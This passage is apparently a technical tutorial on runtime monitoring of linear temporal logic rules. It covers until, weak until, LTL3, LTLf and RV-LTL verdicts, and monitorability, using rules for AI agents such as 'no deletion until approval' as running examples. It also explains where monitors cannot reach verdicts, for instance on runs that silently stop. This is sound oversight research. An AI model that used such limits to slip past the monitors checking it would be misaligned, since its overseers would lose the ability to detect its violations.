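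Not every combination of a safety and a liveness property is co-safe. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) consider the requirement "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", G ¬f ∧ F s. They show that no sound monitor can detect all of its violations or all of its satisfactions. A failure may still follow a success. Their traces may be finite or infinite, but the requirement is neither safety nor co-safety even if only infinite traces are considered. In contrast, the requirement ¬f U s is co-safe, because it bans failures only until the first success.

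### Release

The release operator R is the dual of until, which means that negation turns one into the other:

p R q = ¬(¬p U ¬q).

The formula p R q means that q must hold up to and including the first step where p holds, or forever if p never holds. The complement of a co-safety property is a safety property, so p R q is always a safety property when p and q each depend on a single step. Applying the law to the running example gives delete R ¬approve, which describes exactly the runs that break the strong rule. In these runs, no approval occurs up to and including the first deletion, or at all if nothing is ever deleted.

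The release formula approve R ¬delete forbids deletions up to and including the step of the first approval, whereas until and weak until allow a deletion at that step. A fourth operator, strong release (M), works like release but also requires the releasing event to happen.

| Formula | Must an approval happen? | May a deletion share the step of the first approval? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬delete U approve | yes | yes | co-safety |
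| ¬delete W approve | no | yes | safety |
| approve M ¬delete | yes | no | co-safety |
| approve R ¬delete | no | no | safety |

If the log has one event per step, the two safety formulas are equivalent, and so are the two co-safety formulas.

The operands of release are easy to put in the wrong order. When Vin and Miller explain release in words, they say that p holds up to and including the point where q is true, which reverses the usual definition. A reader who followed that explanation would write ¬delete R approve. Under the usual definition, this formula requires an approval at every step up to and including the first step without a deletion, so an agent that begins with {read} violates it immediately.

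### Writing U when W is meant

The English word "until" does not settle whether q has to happen. Suppose a user asks the database agent only to count the inactive accounts. The agent reads the table and reports a number without deleting anything, and nobody approves anything. Most people would say the agent kept the rule "no deletion until approval", and the run does satisfy ¬delete W approve. But if no approval ever comes, the run violates ¬delete U approve, which requires one.

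This mistake is hard to notice while the agent is running. Monitors for the two formulas raise the same alarms, so a monitor that checks the wrong formula still catches every early deletion. The difference appears when someone checks completed logs and finds a violation in every harmless task. An agent built to satisfy the wrong formula also has to get approval for deletions it will never make, and users who receive many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

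Writing U instead of W by mistake is more serious when the rule applies to each task separately, because it changes the requirement from a safety property to a recurrence property. Let task be true at the steps where the user assigns a new task. The weak rule G(task → (¬delete W approve)) is a safety property. With U, the rule splits into that safety property and G(task → F approve), which requires an approval after every task. This second part is a response property, like G(search → F cite), and the whole rule is no longer co-safe, because another task may always come.

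The opposite mistake is to write W when U is meant. An operator who writes "the account stays frozen until a reviewer has decided" usually wants the reviewer to decide, but W permits a freeze that never ends. Manna and Pnueli describe a specification that forbids two processes from being in their critical sections at once, which a program meets by letting neither process in. They suggest going through the classes of properties and asking whether the system needs a requirement of each kind. For until, this means writing p W q first and then deciding whether to add F q as a separate line. Checking the two lines separately loses nothing, because every bad prefix of p U q is also a bad prefix of p W q.

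Even people who know the logic make mistakes with these formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a talk on robot planning whose short introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They ran three written surveys and one round in which participants reasoned aloud, with students of an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Translating English into LTL was the most common source of errors. People do this translation when they write a requirement, and a monitor will check the formula even if it isn't what the writer meant.

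Language models now do some of this translation, and the wording of the requirement seems to matter. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports higher success rates for requirements with a clear condition and response or a clear "until" ending. Every model correctly translated one requirement that had been rated hard in advance, which says that the system must retry a failed setup until one of several stopping conditions occurs. The models had only a few examples in the prompt and no special training.

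In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o mistranslated a requirement for a navigation system with two inertial units. It treated the "unless" clause as a simple negation and omitted the until operator. The paper identifies the missing operator as strong until, which requires the exception to occur. The engineers may have wanted that, but "unless" does not normally imply that the exception will occur, and Manna and Pnueli use the word for the weak operator.

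### The same rule about the past

A writer can avoid the choice between U and W by stating the rule about the past, as Kekatos and colleagues do. Let O approve ("once") mean that an approval has occurred at this step or an earlier one. Then

¬delete W approve = G(delete → O approve).

If a trace satisfies the right-hand side and contains a deletion, an approval occurs no later than the first deletion, so no deletion precedes that approval. If the trace contains no deletion, ¬delete holds forever. Conversely, if a trace satisfies the left-hand side, any deletion comes at or after the first approval, so an approval has occurred by then. Manna and Pnueli give this equivalence as their basic precedence formula and mention that it can express causal dependence, where one event cannot happen unless another has caused it.

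The past form makes it clear that the rule is a safety property, because it applies G to a statement about the present and earlier steps. To check it, a monitor only needs to remember whether an approval has occurred. Because the formula doesn't require any future event, nobody can require an approval by accident. If the approval must also come strictly before the deletion, the formula is equivalent to approve R ¬delete.

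The past form also makes it easier to stop one approval from covering every later deletion. The operator S ("since") is the mirror image of until, and p S q means that q occurred at this step or earlier and p has held at every step after it. The rule

G(delete → (¬task S approve))

requires an approval for each deletion with no new task assigned after that approval. If the first step of the log assigns a task, this is equivalent to the weak per-task rule G(task → (¬delete W approve)). Once the user assigns a new task, the agent needs a new approval before it can delete anything.

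## What can a monitor conclude before the run has ended?

Suppose the database agent has asked to delete some accounts and the user has not answered. The rule ¬delete U approve is still undecided. If the user never answers and the agent never deletes anything, the monitor can never report that the approval is missing. For some other rules, a monitor can never reach a verdict, however long the run continues.

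### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, take the distinction between good and bad prefixes from the computer scientists Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi and use it to evaluate LTL formulas on finite prefixes. Their three-valued semantics is called LTL3. For a formula φ and a finite prefix u, the verdict is

- true, if u is good, so that uw satisfies φ for every infinite trace w;
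- false, if u is bad, so that uw violates φ for every infinite trace w;
- inconclusive, written "?", in all other cases.

Bauer and colleagues want a third truth value because a tester needs to distinguish a program that has met its requirement from one that has not broken it yet.

Some inconclusive prefixes can never lead to a definite verdict, because no finite continuation makes them good or bad. These prefixes are called ugly. The prefix {read}{read}{ask} is inconclusive for ¬delete U approve but not ugly, because appending {approve} would make it good and appending {delete} would make it bad.

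The rule "the user approves at step 2, or the agent reports infinitely often", X approve ∨ GF report, has ugly prefixes. An approval at step 2 makes the prefix good. Without one, the verdict depends on whether the agent keeps reporting forever, which no finite log can confirm or refute. So {read}{read} is ugly, and there is no reason to keep the monitor running after it.

*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) further divides the inconclusive prefixes by the verdicts a finite continuation can still produce. For ¬delete U approve, both true and false remain possible until the first approval or deletion. For F report, only true is possible before the first report, and for G ¬delete, only false is possible before the first deletion. For an ugly prefix, neither is possible. A program that runs a separate monitor for every user or record can use this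 information to save memory, by discarding any monitor that exists only to raise alarms and can no longer reach false.

### What "inconclusive" means

The verdict "?" means that at least one continuation satisfies the formula and at least one violates it, regardless of how likely each is. Suppose the agent never deletes anything, and a user who has not yet approved does so at each step with probability 1/2, independently of earlier steps. The user then eventually approves with probability 1, so ¬delete U approve holds with probability 1. The verdict is still "?" until the user approves, because LTL3 also counts continuations that have probability 0.

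After a million steps without a deletion, the verdict for G ¬delete is still inconclusive, just as it was before the first step. A person may reasonably trust the agent more by then, but that trust depends on assumptions about how the agent behaves, and LTL3 includes none.

Amjad and colleagues argue that LTL3 is a two-valued logic that leaves some prefixes without a value, and that "?" marks this absence rather than a third truth value. This matters when an engineer combines requirements, because no truth table can give the verdict for "A and B" from the verdicts for A and B. For example, the earlier agent with the rules G(revoke → G ¬report) and F report can't satisfy both once it has revoked its access without reporting. After the one-step prefix {revoke}, each formula is inconclusive, but their conjunction is false. F approve and F report are also inconclusive after {revoke}, but their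 conjunction is inconclusive too.

Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 can't be defined inductively, with the meaning of a formula built from the meanings of its parts. Amjad and colleagues show that verdicts can't be defined this way but sets of traces can. They give each formula two sets, one of the finite and infinite traces that establish it and one of those that refute it. To find the traces that establish "A or B", they combine the sets that establish A and B, then add every prefix whose infinite continuations all lie in the combined set. For example, before the first step, a monitor can't confirm either half of F report ∨ F ¬report, but any first step will confirm one of them. Every infinite continuation of the empty prefix is therefore in the combined set, so the empty prefix is added and the verdict is true from the start.

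### Why definite verdicts never change

If u is a good prefix and a longer prefix v begins with u, every continuation of v is also a continuation of u and satisfies the formula, so v is good too. The same argument works for bad prefixes. A monitor can therefore stop reading after its first definite verdict. It gives this verdict as early as possible, at the run's shortest good or bad prefix.

A final verdict applies only to the formula and is not a judgement of the agent. In the six-step run, the verdict for ¬delete U approve becomes true at step 5 and stays true even if the agent later deletes the entire billing table.

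The verdict also depends on which continuations the monitor considers. Bauer and colleagues consider every continuation, whereas Bollig also defines monitors that have a model of the system and consider only the continuations that the model allows. Suppose the code around the database agent permanently disables the deletion tool once the agent has sent its report. A monitor whose model includes this fact can confirm G ¬delete when the agent sends the report, provided the agent has deleted nothing before then. No monitor can confirm G ¬delete without such a model. Bollig proves that definite verdicts are permanent for monitors with a model too, even if they observe only some of the propositions. A wrong model can produce a wrong verdict. The results below are for monitors that consider every continuation, as is usual for a black-box system.

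### Rewriting the formula after each step

A monitor can compute the verdict by replacing the formula after each step with what the rest of the trace must satisfy. This technique is called formula progression, and Amjad and colleagues trace it to work on automated planning. A proposition becomes true or false, depending on whether the current set contains it. The formula X φ becomes φ. For ¬, ∧ and ∨, the algorithm rewrites each part separately. For until, it uses the law p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q)). For example, if p and q are single propositions, a step with p but not q turns p U q into false ∨ (true ∧ (p U q)), which simplifies back to p U q.

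After each step, the formula is true, false or unchanged, so the monitor needs only three states. It starts in a state with output "?" and stays there as long as each step has p but not q. A step with q takes it to a state with output "true", and a step with neither takes it to a state with output "false". It never leaves either of these states. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) calls them trap states and notes that a monitor of minimal size has at most one with each output. The monitor for G p, for example, has none with output "true".

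For the six-step run of the database agent, the monitor for ¬delete U approve works as follows:

| Step | Propositions true at this step | Formula for the rest of the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| before step 1 | – | ¬delete U approve | ? |
| 1 | ∅ | ¬delete U approve | ? |
| 2 | {read} | ¬delete U approve | ? |
| 3 | {read, billing} | ¬delete U approve | ? |
| 4 | {ask} | ¬delete U approve | ? |
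| 5 | {approve} | true | true |
| 6 | {delete} | true | true |

In the run {read}{delete}{ask}{approve}, the verdicts are "?", false, false and false. In {read}{read}{ask}, the verdict is "?" at every step.

For more complicated formulas, progression gives the LTL3 verdict only if the program simplifies the result completely. Take the agent that revokes its access at step 1 and must still report. After that step, the remaining formula is

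G(revoke → G ¬report) ∧ G ¬report ∧ F report.

The last two parts contradict each other, so the verdict should be false. A program that can only simplify expressions such as "true ∧ φ" doesn't detect the contradiction. It keeps outputting "?" and never raises an alarm if the agent never reports.

Amjad and colleagues prove that progression agrees with LTL3 if the program recognises every formula that is always true or always false. The program can do this by translating the remaining formula and its negation into Büchi automata and checking whether each accepts at least one trace, but doing so at every step is slow. Without simplification, the formula can also grow exponentially. Amjad and colleagues cite two teams who found that simplifying at each step kept formulas manageable in most practical cases, and a third that warns of exceptions.

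### Building the monitor in advance

Bauer and colleagues do the expensive work before the run starts. Their construction produces a finite-state machine for any LTL formula φ:

1. Write down φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying it. The automaton may be nondeterministic, which means that one step can lead to several possible states.
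3. For each state, check whether the automaton could accept some infinite trace if it started there.
4. Make the states that pass this check the accepting states of a new automaton that reads finite prefixes. It accepts a prefix exactly when some continuation satisfies the formula.
5. Make both new automata deterministic by using sets of the old states as new states.
6. Run the two side by side and merge equivalent states. If the automaton for ¬φ rejects the prefix, no continuation violates φ, so the output is true. If the automaton for φ rejects it, the output is false. If both accept it, the output is "?".

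The paper applies the construction to ¬spawn U init, the rule that a C++ program must not start new threads before it has finished initialising. Running the two automata side by side gives four states, and merging equivalent states leaves the same three-state machine as for ¬delete U approve.

Step 2 can produce an automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and step 5 can cause a second exponential increase. In the worst case, a formula of length n produces on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Some formulas need that many states in any single deterministic machine, so a better construction would not avoid this. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second increase by doing step 5 during the run. Their program stores the set of states that the nondeterministic automaton could currently be in and updates it after each event.

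The worst case seems to be rare. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for specification patterns that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues had collected from real software projects. Almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. For these formulas, a monitor is limited by not having seen the rest of the run rather than by the computation needed to reach a verdict.

### Strong and weak until get the same verdicts

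Strong until (p U q) and weak until (p W q) have the same bad prefixes, because the weak version is the safety closure of the strong one. If p and q are independent, the two also have the same good prefixes, so a three-valued monitor gives the same verdict for both at every step.

To see this, sort all finite prefixes by what has happened so far:

- If q has happened and p held at every step before it, every continuation satisfies both formulas. Both verdicts are true.
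- If some step had neither p nor q, and q had not happened before it, every continuation violates both formulas. Both verdicts are false.
- If every step so far had p and none had q, the next step may have q, which would satisfy both formulas, or neither p nor q, which would violate both. Both verdicts are "?".

Every prefix belongs to one of these groups. The formulas p W q and p U q differ only on infinite traces in which p holds forever and q never happens. Such traces satisfy p W q and violate p U q. Every prefix of such a trace belongs to the last group, so the monitor outputs "?" forever for both formulas.

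The two formulas therefore have the same minimal monitor, so an engineer can't tell whether a monitor's author meant U or W by testing it on any number of finite logs. A verdict of true for ¬delete W approve means that an approval has occurred, even though the formula doesn't require one. If the agent only counts the inactive accounts and nobody approves anything, the verdict stays at "?" for both formulas.

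Formula progression gives an algebraic reason for this result. Weak until obeys the same law as strong until,

p W q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p W q)),

and progression uses nothing else about either operator. The law has several solutions, of which strong until is the smallest and weak until the largest. An example in between is (p U q) ∨ (G p ∧ GF report), which permits an endless wait only if the agent reports infinitely often during it. Any property that contains p U q and lies inside p W q has all the good and bad prefixes that these two share, and no others. A monitor therefore can't separate this third requirement from U and W either.

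The proof requires that q can hold at some steps and that both p and q can be false at others. Mistakes in mapping events to propositions can break these conditions. If the engineer maps the deletion tool's required argument to approve, as in the earlier example, ¬delete W approve is true before the first step, while ¬delete U approve is inconclusive until the first approval. If no event in the log counts as an approval, ¬delete U approve is false before the first step, and ¬delete W approve reduces to G ¬delete.

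By default, the construction of Bauer and colleagues treats every set of propositions as a possible step, so it produces the usual three-state machine even with such a mapping. An engineer can instead restrict the construction to steps that the log can contain, then compare the verdicts of the strong and weak versions for the empty prefix. If the verdicts differ, the mapping contains one of these two mistakes. This check takes little work because the agent doesn't have to run.

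An operator who needs to know that an approval is missing has to supplement the prefix with either a deadline or the information that the run is over.

### Requests that wait for an answer

For strong until, the monitor can at least detect early deletions, but the response property G(r → F a), "every request is eventually answered", never gets a definite verdict. After any prefix u, if a is true at every later step, every request gets an answer and the trace satisfies the formula. If the next step instead has a request but no answer, and a never happens again, the trace violates it. So u is neither good nor bad. Since this holds for every prefix, including the empty one, every prefix is ugly.

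The hospital rule G(alarm → F alert) has this form. A three-valued monitor for it outputs "?" whether the agent alerts a nurse after every alarm or ignores all of them. Chen and colleagues point out that writing code to handle such a monitor's verdicts wastes time, and that running the monitor slows the system down without any benefit.

Formula progression does distinguish the two agents. After each step, the remaining formula is G(r → F a) if no request is waiting, and F a ∧ G(r → F a) if one is. Neither formula can ever become true or false, so minimisation merges them into a single state and discards the difference. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, adds a fourth verdict to capture such information as a provisional judgement that later steps may overturn.

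Adding a condition on the time between request and answer allows the monitor to detect some violations. The formula G(r → (p U q)) requires p to hold from each request until q happens. Like the per-task approval rule, it splits into a safety property and a response property:

G(r → (p U q)) = G(r → (p W q)) ∧ G(r → F q).

If a prefix does not refute the safety part, extending it with q at every step gives a run that satisfies both parts. So the bad prefixes of the whole formula are exactly those of its safety part.

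For the database agent, the prefix {task}{read}{delete} refutes G(task → (¬delete U approve)). In the run {task}{read}{read}…, where no approval ever comes, the monitor can't report a violation. It can't confirm the rule either, because the user may assign another task and the agent may then delete something without approval.

Leaving out the G changes which verdicts a monitor can reach. Chen and colleagues compare G(r → (¬u U n)) with r → (¬u U n) for software components that register for notifications (r), receive them (n) and later unregister (u). The first formula can only become false, while the second, which covers only a registration at the first step, can become true or false. A developer who meant the second but typed the first could spot the mistake with a tool that lists the possible verdicts, but not with one that only reports whether each formula is monitorable, because both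 are.

### What "monitorable" means

In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined when a property is monitorable after a given prefix: some finite continuation must still lead to a definite verdict. Later authors disagree about which prefixes must meet this condition. Amjad and colleagues compare three definitions:

- A property is weakly monitorable if it has at least one good or bad prefix. A definite verdict is then possible before the first step, but the monitor may lose this possibility later.
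- A property is monitorable in the sense of Bauer and colleagues if it has no ugly prefix. A definite verdict then always remains possible, but it may never come.
- A property is strongly monitorable if every infinite trace has a good or bad prefix. A definite verdict is then certain to come.

Every strongly monitorable property is monitorable, and every monitorable property is weakly monitorable, but neither converse holds. X approve ∨ GF report is weakly monitorable because an approval at step 2 confirms it, but it isn't monitorable because {read}{read} is an ugly prefix, after which no continuation can produce a verdict. G p is monitorable because a step without p can refute it at any time, but it isn't strongly monitorable because {p}{p}{p}… never gets a verdict. G(r → F a) is not even weakly monitorable.

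Amjad and colleagues also describe the three classes using the topology of traces. The boundary of a property is the set of traces that never get a definite verdict. It equals the property's safety closure minus the largest co-safety property inside the original. For p U q, the boundary consists of the traces in which p holds forever and q never happens. A property is weakly monitorable if some trace lies outside its boundary, monitorable if every prefix has a continuation outside the boundary, and strongly monitorable if the boundary is empty.

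Strong monitorability is too strict for most rules about agents. Amjad and colleagues prove that a property is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety and a co-safety property. Since only finitely many kinds of step are possible, a monitor always reaches a verdict on such a property within some fixed number of steps. A rule that applies for as long as the agent runs, such as G ¬delete, can't meet this condition.

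Weak monitorability is too lenient, and combining two weakly monitorable rules can produce one that is not weakly monitorable. "The user approves at step 2, or the agent reports infinitely often" and "the user does not approve at step 2, or the agent reports infinitely often" are both weakly monitorable. Together they require exactly that the agent reports infinitely often (GF report), and a monitor can never reach a verdict on that.

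If two properties are monitorable in the sense of having no ugly prefix, so are their conjunction, their disjunction and their negations. For the conjunction, any prefix can be extended until the first property has a definite verdict. If that verdict is false, the conjunction is false too. If it is true, the prefix can be extended further until the second property has a verdict, which then decides the conjunction. This argument fails for infinitely many properties. "The agent reports at least i times" is monitorable for each number i, but together these properties require the agent to report infinitely often, which no finite prefix can confirm or rule out.

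Since safety and co-safety properties have no ugly prefixes, their Boolean combinations, which Manna and Pnueli call obligation properties, are also monitorable. Bauer and colleagues use this to argue against the common belief that monitoring is suitable only for safety properties. For example, ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p isn't a safety property, because {q}{q}{q}… violates it without a bad prefix, and it isn't a co-safety property, because {p}{p}{p}… satisfies it without a good prefix. It is still monitorable, because every prefix can be extended to one that gives a definite verdict.

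However, this definition does not guarantee that the monitor can detect the violations that matter. Suppose the hospital adds a second requirement to its response rule, that the agent never crashes:

G(alarm → F alert) ∧ G ¬crash.

This combined rule has no ugly prefix, because a crash can refute it at any time. It therefore counts as monitorable, although a monitor still can't detect an ignored alarm. Amjad and colleagues use a similar construction to make any property monitorable, by adding an event c and accepting every trace in which c occurs. Knowing that a requirement is monitorable is therefore less useful than knowing which verdicts it can receive and on which traces it never receives one.

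Chen and colleagues wrote a program called Monic that determines which verdicts remain possible, and tested it on 97 formulas from Dwyer and colleagues' collection. It classified 55 as monitorable, of which 40 could only become false, 6 could only become true and 9 could become either. The other 42 had an ugly prefix. Dwyer and colleagues had collected the formulas for checking models of software, which can consider infinite runs, so an engineer should check that a formula is monitorable before using it in a monitor.

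This check is easy to get wrong by hand. Bauer and colleagues had classified the same 97 formulas by inspecting the monitors, but Monic reported one as monitorable that they had classified as non-monitorable. Chen and colleagues examined that formula's monitor and found that every state could still reach the verdict false, so the formula is monitorable. Monic took 0.07 seconds for all 97 formulas on an ordinary laptop, although its worst-case complexity is as high as that of building the monitor. Bollig gives the known bounds for deciding whether an LTL formula is monitorable: the problem is at least as hard as any solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and an exponential amount is enough to solve it.

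The table lists the possible verdicts for eight formulas, where all the letters stand for independent propositions.

| Formula | Can become true | Can become false | Traces that never get a definite verdict | Narrowest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X p | yes | yes | none | strongly monitorable |
| G p | no | yes | all that satisfy the formula | monitorable |
| F q | yes | no | all that violate the formula | monitorable |
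| p U q | yes | yes | p forever and q never, which violates the formula | monitorable |
| p W q | yes | yes | p forever and q never, which satisfies the formula | monitorable |
| G(r → (p U q)) | no | yes | all that satisfy G(r → (p W q)) | monitorable |
| X b ∨ GF a | yes | no | all without b at step 2 | weakly monitorable |
| G(r → F a) | no | no | all | not even weakly monitorable |

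## What changes when the run ends or is cut off?

The strong rule ¬delete U approve and the weak rule ¬delete W approve get the same three-valued verdict at every step, because they differ only on a run that continues forever with neither a deletion nor an approval. But most agent runs end. If a run ends before any deletion or approval, approval can no longer arrive, so the strong rule is violated and the weak rule is satisfied.

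### LTL on a complete finite trace

LTLf is LTL interpreted over complete finite traces. The table gives its operators for a trace of n steps, as defined in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026), which follows a 2013 paper by Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi.

| Formula | Condition for truth at step i of n |
|---|---|
| X p (strong next) | i < n, and p is true at step i + 1 |
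| N p (weak next) | i = n, or p is true at step i + 1 |
| F q | q is true at some step from i to n |
| G p | p is true at every step from i to n |
| p U q | q is true at some step j from i to n, and p is true at every step from i up to but not including j |
| p W q | p U q is true at step i, or G p is |

Every formula is either true or false on a completed trace, so no third verdict is needed. Suppose the database agent produces {read}{read}{ask} and then ends its run. It has deleted nothing and nobody has approved anything, so ¬delete U approve is false and ¬delete W approve is true. The safety part of the strong rule held throughout, so the violation comes entirely from the liveness part, F approve, which had no effect on any verdict during the run. A finite observation can refute F approve here because it is the whole trace, not a prefix of a longer one.

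On infinite traces, strong and weak until obey the same law, which is why formula progression cannot separate them. On finite traces each needs its own version of "next":

p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q))

p W q = q ∨ (p ∧ N(p W q))

At the last step, X φ is false and N φ is true for any formula φ. If a monitor still has p U q left to check when the run ends, the verdict is false, and if it has p W q left, the verdict is true.

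A minimal three-valued monitor doesn't always store enough information to do this. For the hospital rule G(alarm → F alert), it has only one state, so it can't record whether an alarm is still unanswered when the run ends. A monitor for LTLf needs two states for this rule. A program can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton. Weinhuber and colleagues note that such an automaton is much easier to minimise than one for infinite traces.

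Some formulas change their meaning when a trace is finite. On infinite traces, GF a ("infinitely often") and FG a ("always from some point on") are different requirements, but on a finite trace both mean that a is true at the last step. X approve and X ¬approve are both false at the last step of a finite trace, although exactly one of them is true at every step of an infinite trace. An engineer who reuses a formula written for infinite traces should check that it still means what its author intended.

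### Provisional verdicts during the run

A monitor could apply LTLf after every step, as if the run had just ended. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) notes that this fails impartiality and anticipation, its names for two requirements that Bauer and colleagues set for any semantics used in monitoring. An impartial semantics gives no definite verdict that a later step could overturn. LTLf breaks this requirement for F report, which is false after {read} and true after {read}{report}. An anticipatory semantics gives a definite verdict as soon as every continuation would lead to it. LTLf breaks this requirement for X approve ∨ X ¬approve, which every infinite trace satisfies but which is false on a trace of one step.

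Bauer and colleagues responded with a four-valued logic, RV-LTL. It keeps the three-valued verdicts true and false, and replaces "?" with one of two provisional verdicts:

- presumably true, if the prefix satisfies the formula under LTLf;
- presumably false, if the prefix violates the formula under LTLf.

For the six-step run of the database agent, the verdicts are as follows:

| Step | Propositions true at this step | Three-valued verdict for both rules | RV-LTL, ¬delete U approve | RV-LTL, ¬delete W approve |
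|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | ? | presumably false | presumably true |
| 2 | {read} | ? | presumably false | presumably true |
| 3 | {read, billing} | ? | presumably false | presumably true |
| 4 | {ask} | ? | presumably false | presumably true |
| 5 | {approve} | true | true | true |
| 6 | {delete} | true | true | true |

A provisional verdict can be reversed as the run continues. The strong rule goes from "presumably false" to true at step 5. In the run {read}{delete}, the weak rule goes from "presumably true" to false at step 2. "Presumably true" means only that the formula would be true if the run stopped now, not that it will probably turn out to be true.

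For these two rules, the provisional verdict depends on whether the until operator is strong or weak, not on what the agent does. The strong rule never gets "presumably true", because any trace that satisfies it under LTLf already contains the approval and is a good prefix. The weak rule never gets "presumably false", because a trace can violate it under LTLf only if it already contains an early deletion. If "presumably false" were treated as an alarm, the strong rule would trigger one at the first step of almost every run.

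RV-LTL is more useful for the hospital rule. Its verdict is "presumably false" while an alarm is unanswered and "presumably true" otherwise, so an agent that ignores every alarm gets different verdicts from one that answers them.

However, *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) calls it ad hoc to treat an unfinished trace as a finished one. In its example, a light that keeps switching off and on seems to satisfy "on infinitely often", but the provisional verdict depends only on whether the light was on at the last observed step. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) makes a similar criticism using a response rule for which two different traces both get "presumably false", and proposes a semantics that also takes earlier observations into account. RV-LTL works well for listing the obligations that are still open,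 but it is a poor guide to whether the agent will meet them.

### The four states of a business process

Programs that supervise business processes use the same four-way classification. A purchase order, for example, is opened, goes through several tasks and is closed, so its complete trace is finite. Analysts write the constraints on such a process in DECLARE, a language whose constraints have a standard translation into LTLf. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) tracks each constraint through four truth values, which correspond to those of RV-LTL:

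| State of the constraint | RV-LTL verdict |
|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | true |
| currently satisfied | presumably true |
| currently violated | presumably false |
| permanently violated | false |

"Currently violated" describes an open obligation better than "presumably false" does. If a customer has paid for an order that the firm has not yet shipped, nobody has done anything wrong, but the firm can't close the order.

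*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) builds one automaton per constraint, with states coloured by the four truth values, and another for all the constraints together. The combined automaton detects conflicts early. For example, if the agent described earlier revokes its own access before reporting, the ban on reporting is currently satisfied and the duty to report is currently violated, but the combination is permanently violated.

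These states differ slightly from the RV-LTL verdicts because here every continuation is finite. For example, the rule G(search → X F search) requires every search to be followed by another. An agent that searches forever satisfies it, so RV-LTL gives only "presumably false" after the first search. But in any run that ends, no search follows the last one. A monitor that considers only finite continuations therefore reports a permanent violation at the first search, which is the better verdict for an agent that is certain to stop.

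### Robust LTL

Robust LTL grades how badly a trace violates a formula. For G p, it distinguishes four claims: p always holds, p holds from some point on, p holds infinitely often, and p holds at least once. A truth value has one bit for each claim. Since each claim implies the next, only five values are possible, from 1111 (p always holds) to 0000 (p never holds).

In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018) construct monitors that report 0, 1 or "?" for each bit. Their example is a drone that must remain stable throughout its mission but has a shaky take-off. An ordinary monitor reports a violation at once and nothing afterwards. The robust monitor starts with 0??? and changes to 0??1 when the drone becomes stable, although it is still unknown whether the drone will stay that way.

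The running example benefits from this only if it is written with the release operator. Robust until adds no grades of its own when its operands are single propositions, so the four bits for ¬delete U approve are always equal. For approve R ¬delete, which is equivalent to the weak rule if the log has one event per step, the run {read}{delete}{ask}{approve} produces ???1, 0??1, 0??1 and 0111. The final value means that the agent broke the rule but can't break it again.

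Mascle and colleagues report that every formula in Bauer and colleagues' experiments is monitorable under the robust semantics, whereas 44% are not monitorable under the three-valued one. This improvement is smaller than it sounds, since a monitor may be able to determine only the weakest bit. For the hospital rule, the robust monitor outputs ???1 after the first step without an alarm, and the other three bits stay at "?" forever, even if the agent ignores every alarm.

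### When another step may or may not come

LTL3 assumes that the trace continues forever, and LTLf assumes that it has ended. If a monitor has received nothing for a minute, it may be unable to determine whether the agent is waiting for a slow tool or has crashed. In that case, a definite verdict must be correct both if the run has ended and for every way it could continue.

*Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) uses a condition of this kind for reinforcement-learning agents. After each step, its algorithm labels every part of a formula true, false or open. It may label a part true only if that part holds on the trace so far and on every finite continuation. Suppose an agent must collect two keys, written F keyA ∧ F keyB. When it has only key A, F keyA is true, while F keyB and the whole formula remain open. The algorithm can also label a formula open because it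 fails to resolve it, as with φ ∧ ¬φ, which no trace satisfies.

Not knowing whether the run is over severely limits what a monitor can decide. A monitor is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it accepts every run that satisfies the property and rejects every run that violates it. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) proves that when runs may be finite or infinite, only two properties have a monitor that is both sound and complete, the one that every run satisfies and the one that no run satisfies.

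Aceto and colleagues prove this in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*. A run may end before its first event, so a complete monitor must already have a verdict for the empty trace. Verdicts are irrevocable, so this verdict also applies to every longer run. Since the monitor is sound, either all runs satisfy the property or all runs violate it.

If every trace is infinite, a monitor can decide the property "the user approves at the first step" after one step. If a run can end before its first step, the empty run violates the property, so a complete monitor has to reject before seeing anything. It would then also reject a run that begins with {approve}, which satisfies the property. The same problem affects "initialise occurs within the first ten actions", an example Aceto and colleagues give of a property that a monitor can decide completely on infinite traces. If the program stops silently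 after four actions without initialising, the monitor keeps waiting for a fifth.

A monitor can detect every violation of a property only if the property is prefix-closed, which means that if a run satisfies it, so does the same run cut off at any earlier step. It can detect every satisfaction only if the property is closed under extension, which means that a run that satisfies it will still satisfy it however the run continues. The weak rule ¬delete W approve is prefix-closed, and a monitor can detect all its violations. The strong rule is closed under extension, and a monitor can detect all its satisfactions, but it can't detect the violation when a run silently stops before any approval.

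The theorem assumes that the end of a run leaves no record. If the code around the agent writes a final event, end, an engineer can include it in the formulas:

- (¬delete ∧ ¬end) U approve for the strong rule;
- ¬delete W (approve ∨ end) for the weak rule.

If the run ends before any approval or deletion, the final event completes a bad prefix for the strong rule and a good prefix for the weak one. A three-valued monitor then gives the same verdicts as LTLf. It still has no verdict for a run that waits forever, because no final event arrives.

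### Finished, stopped or truncated

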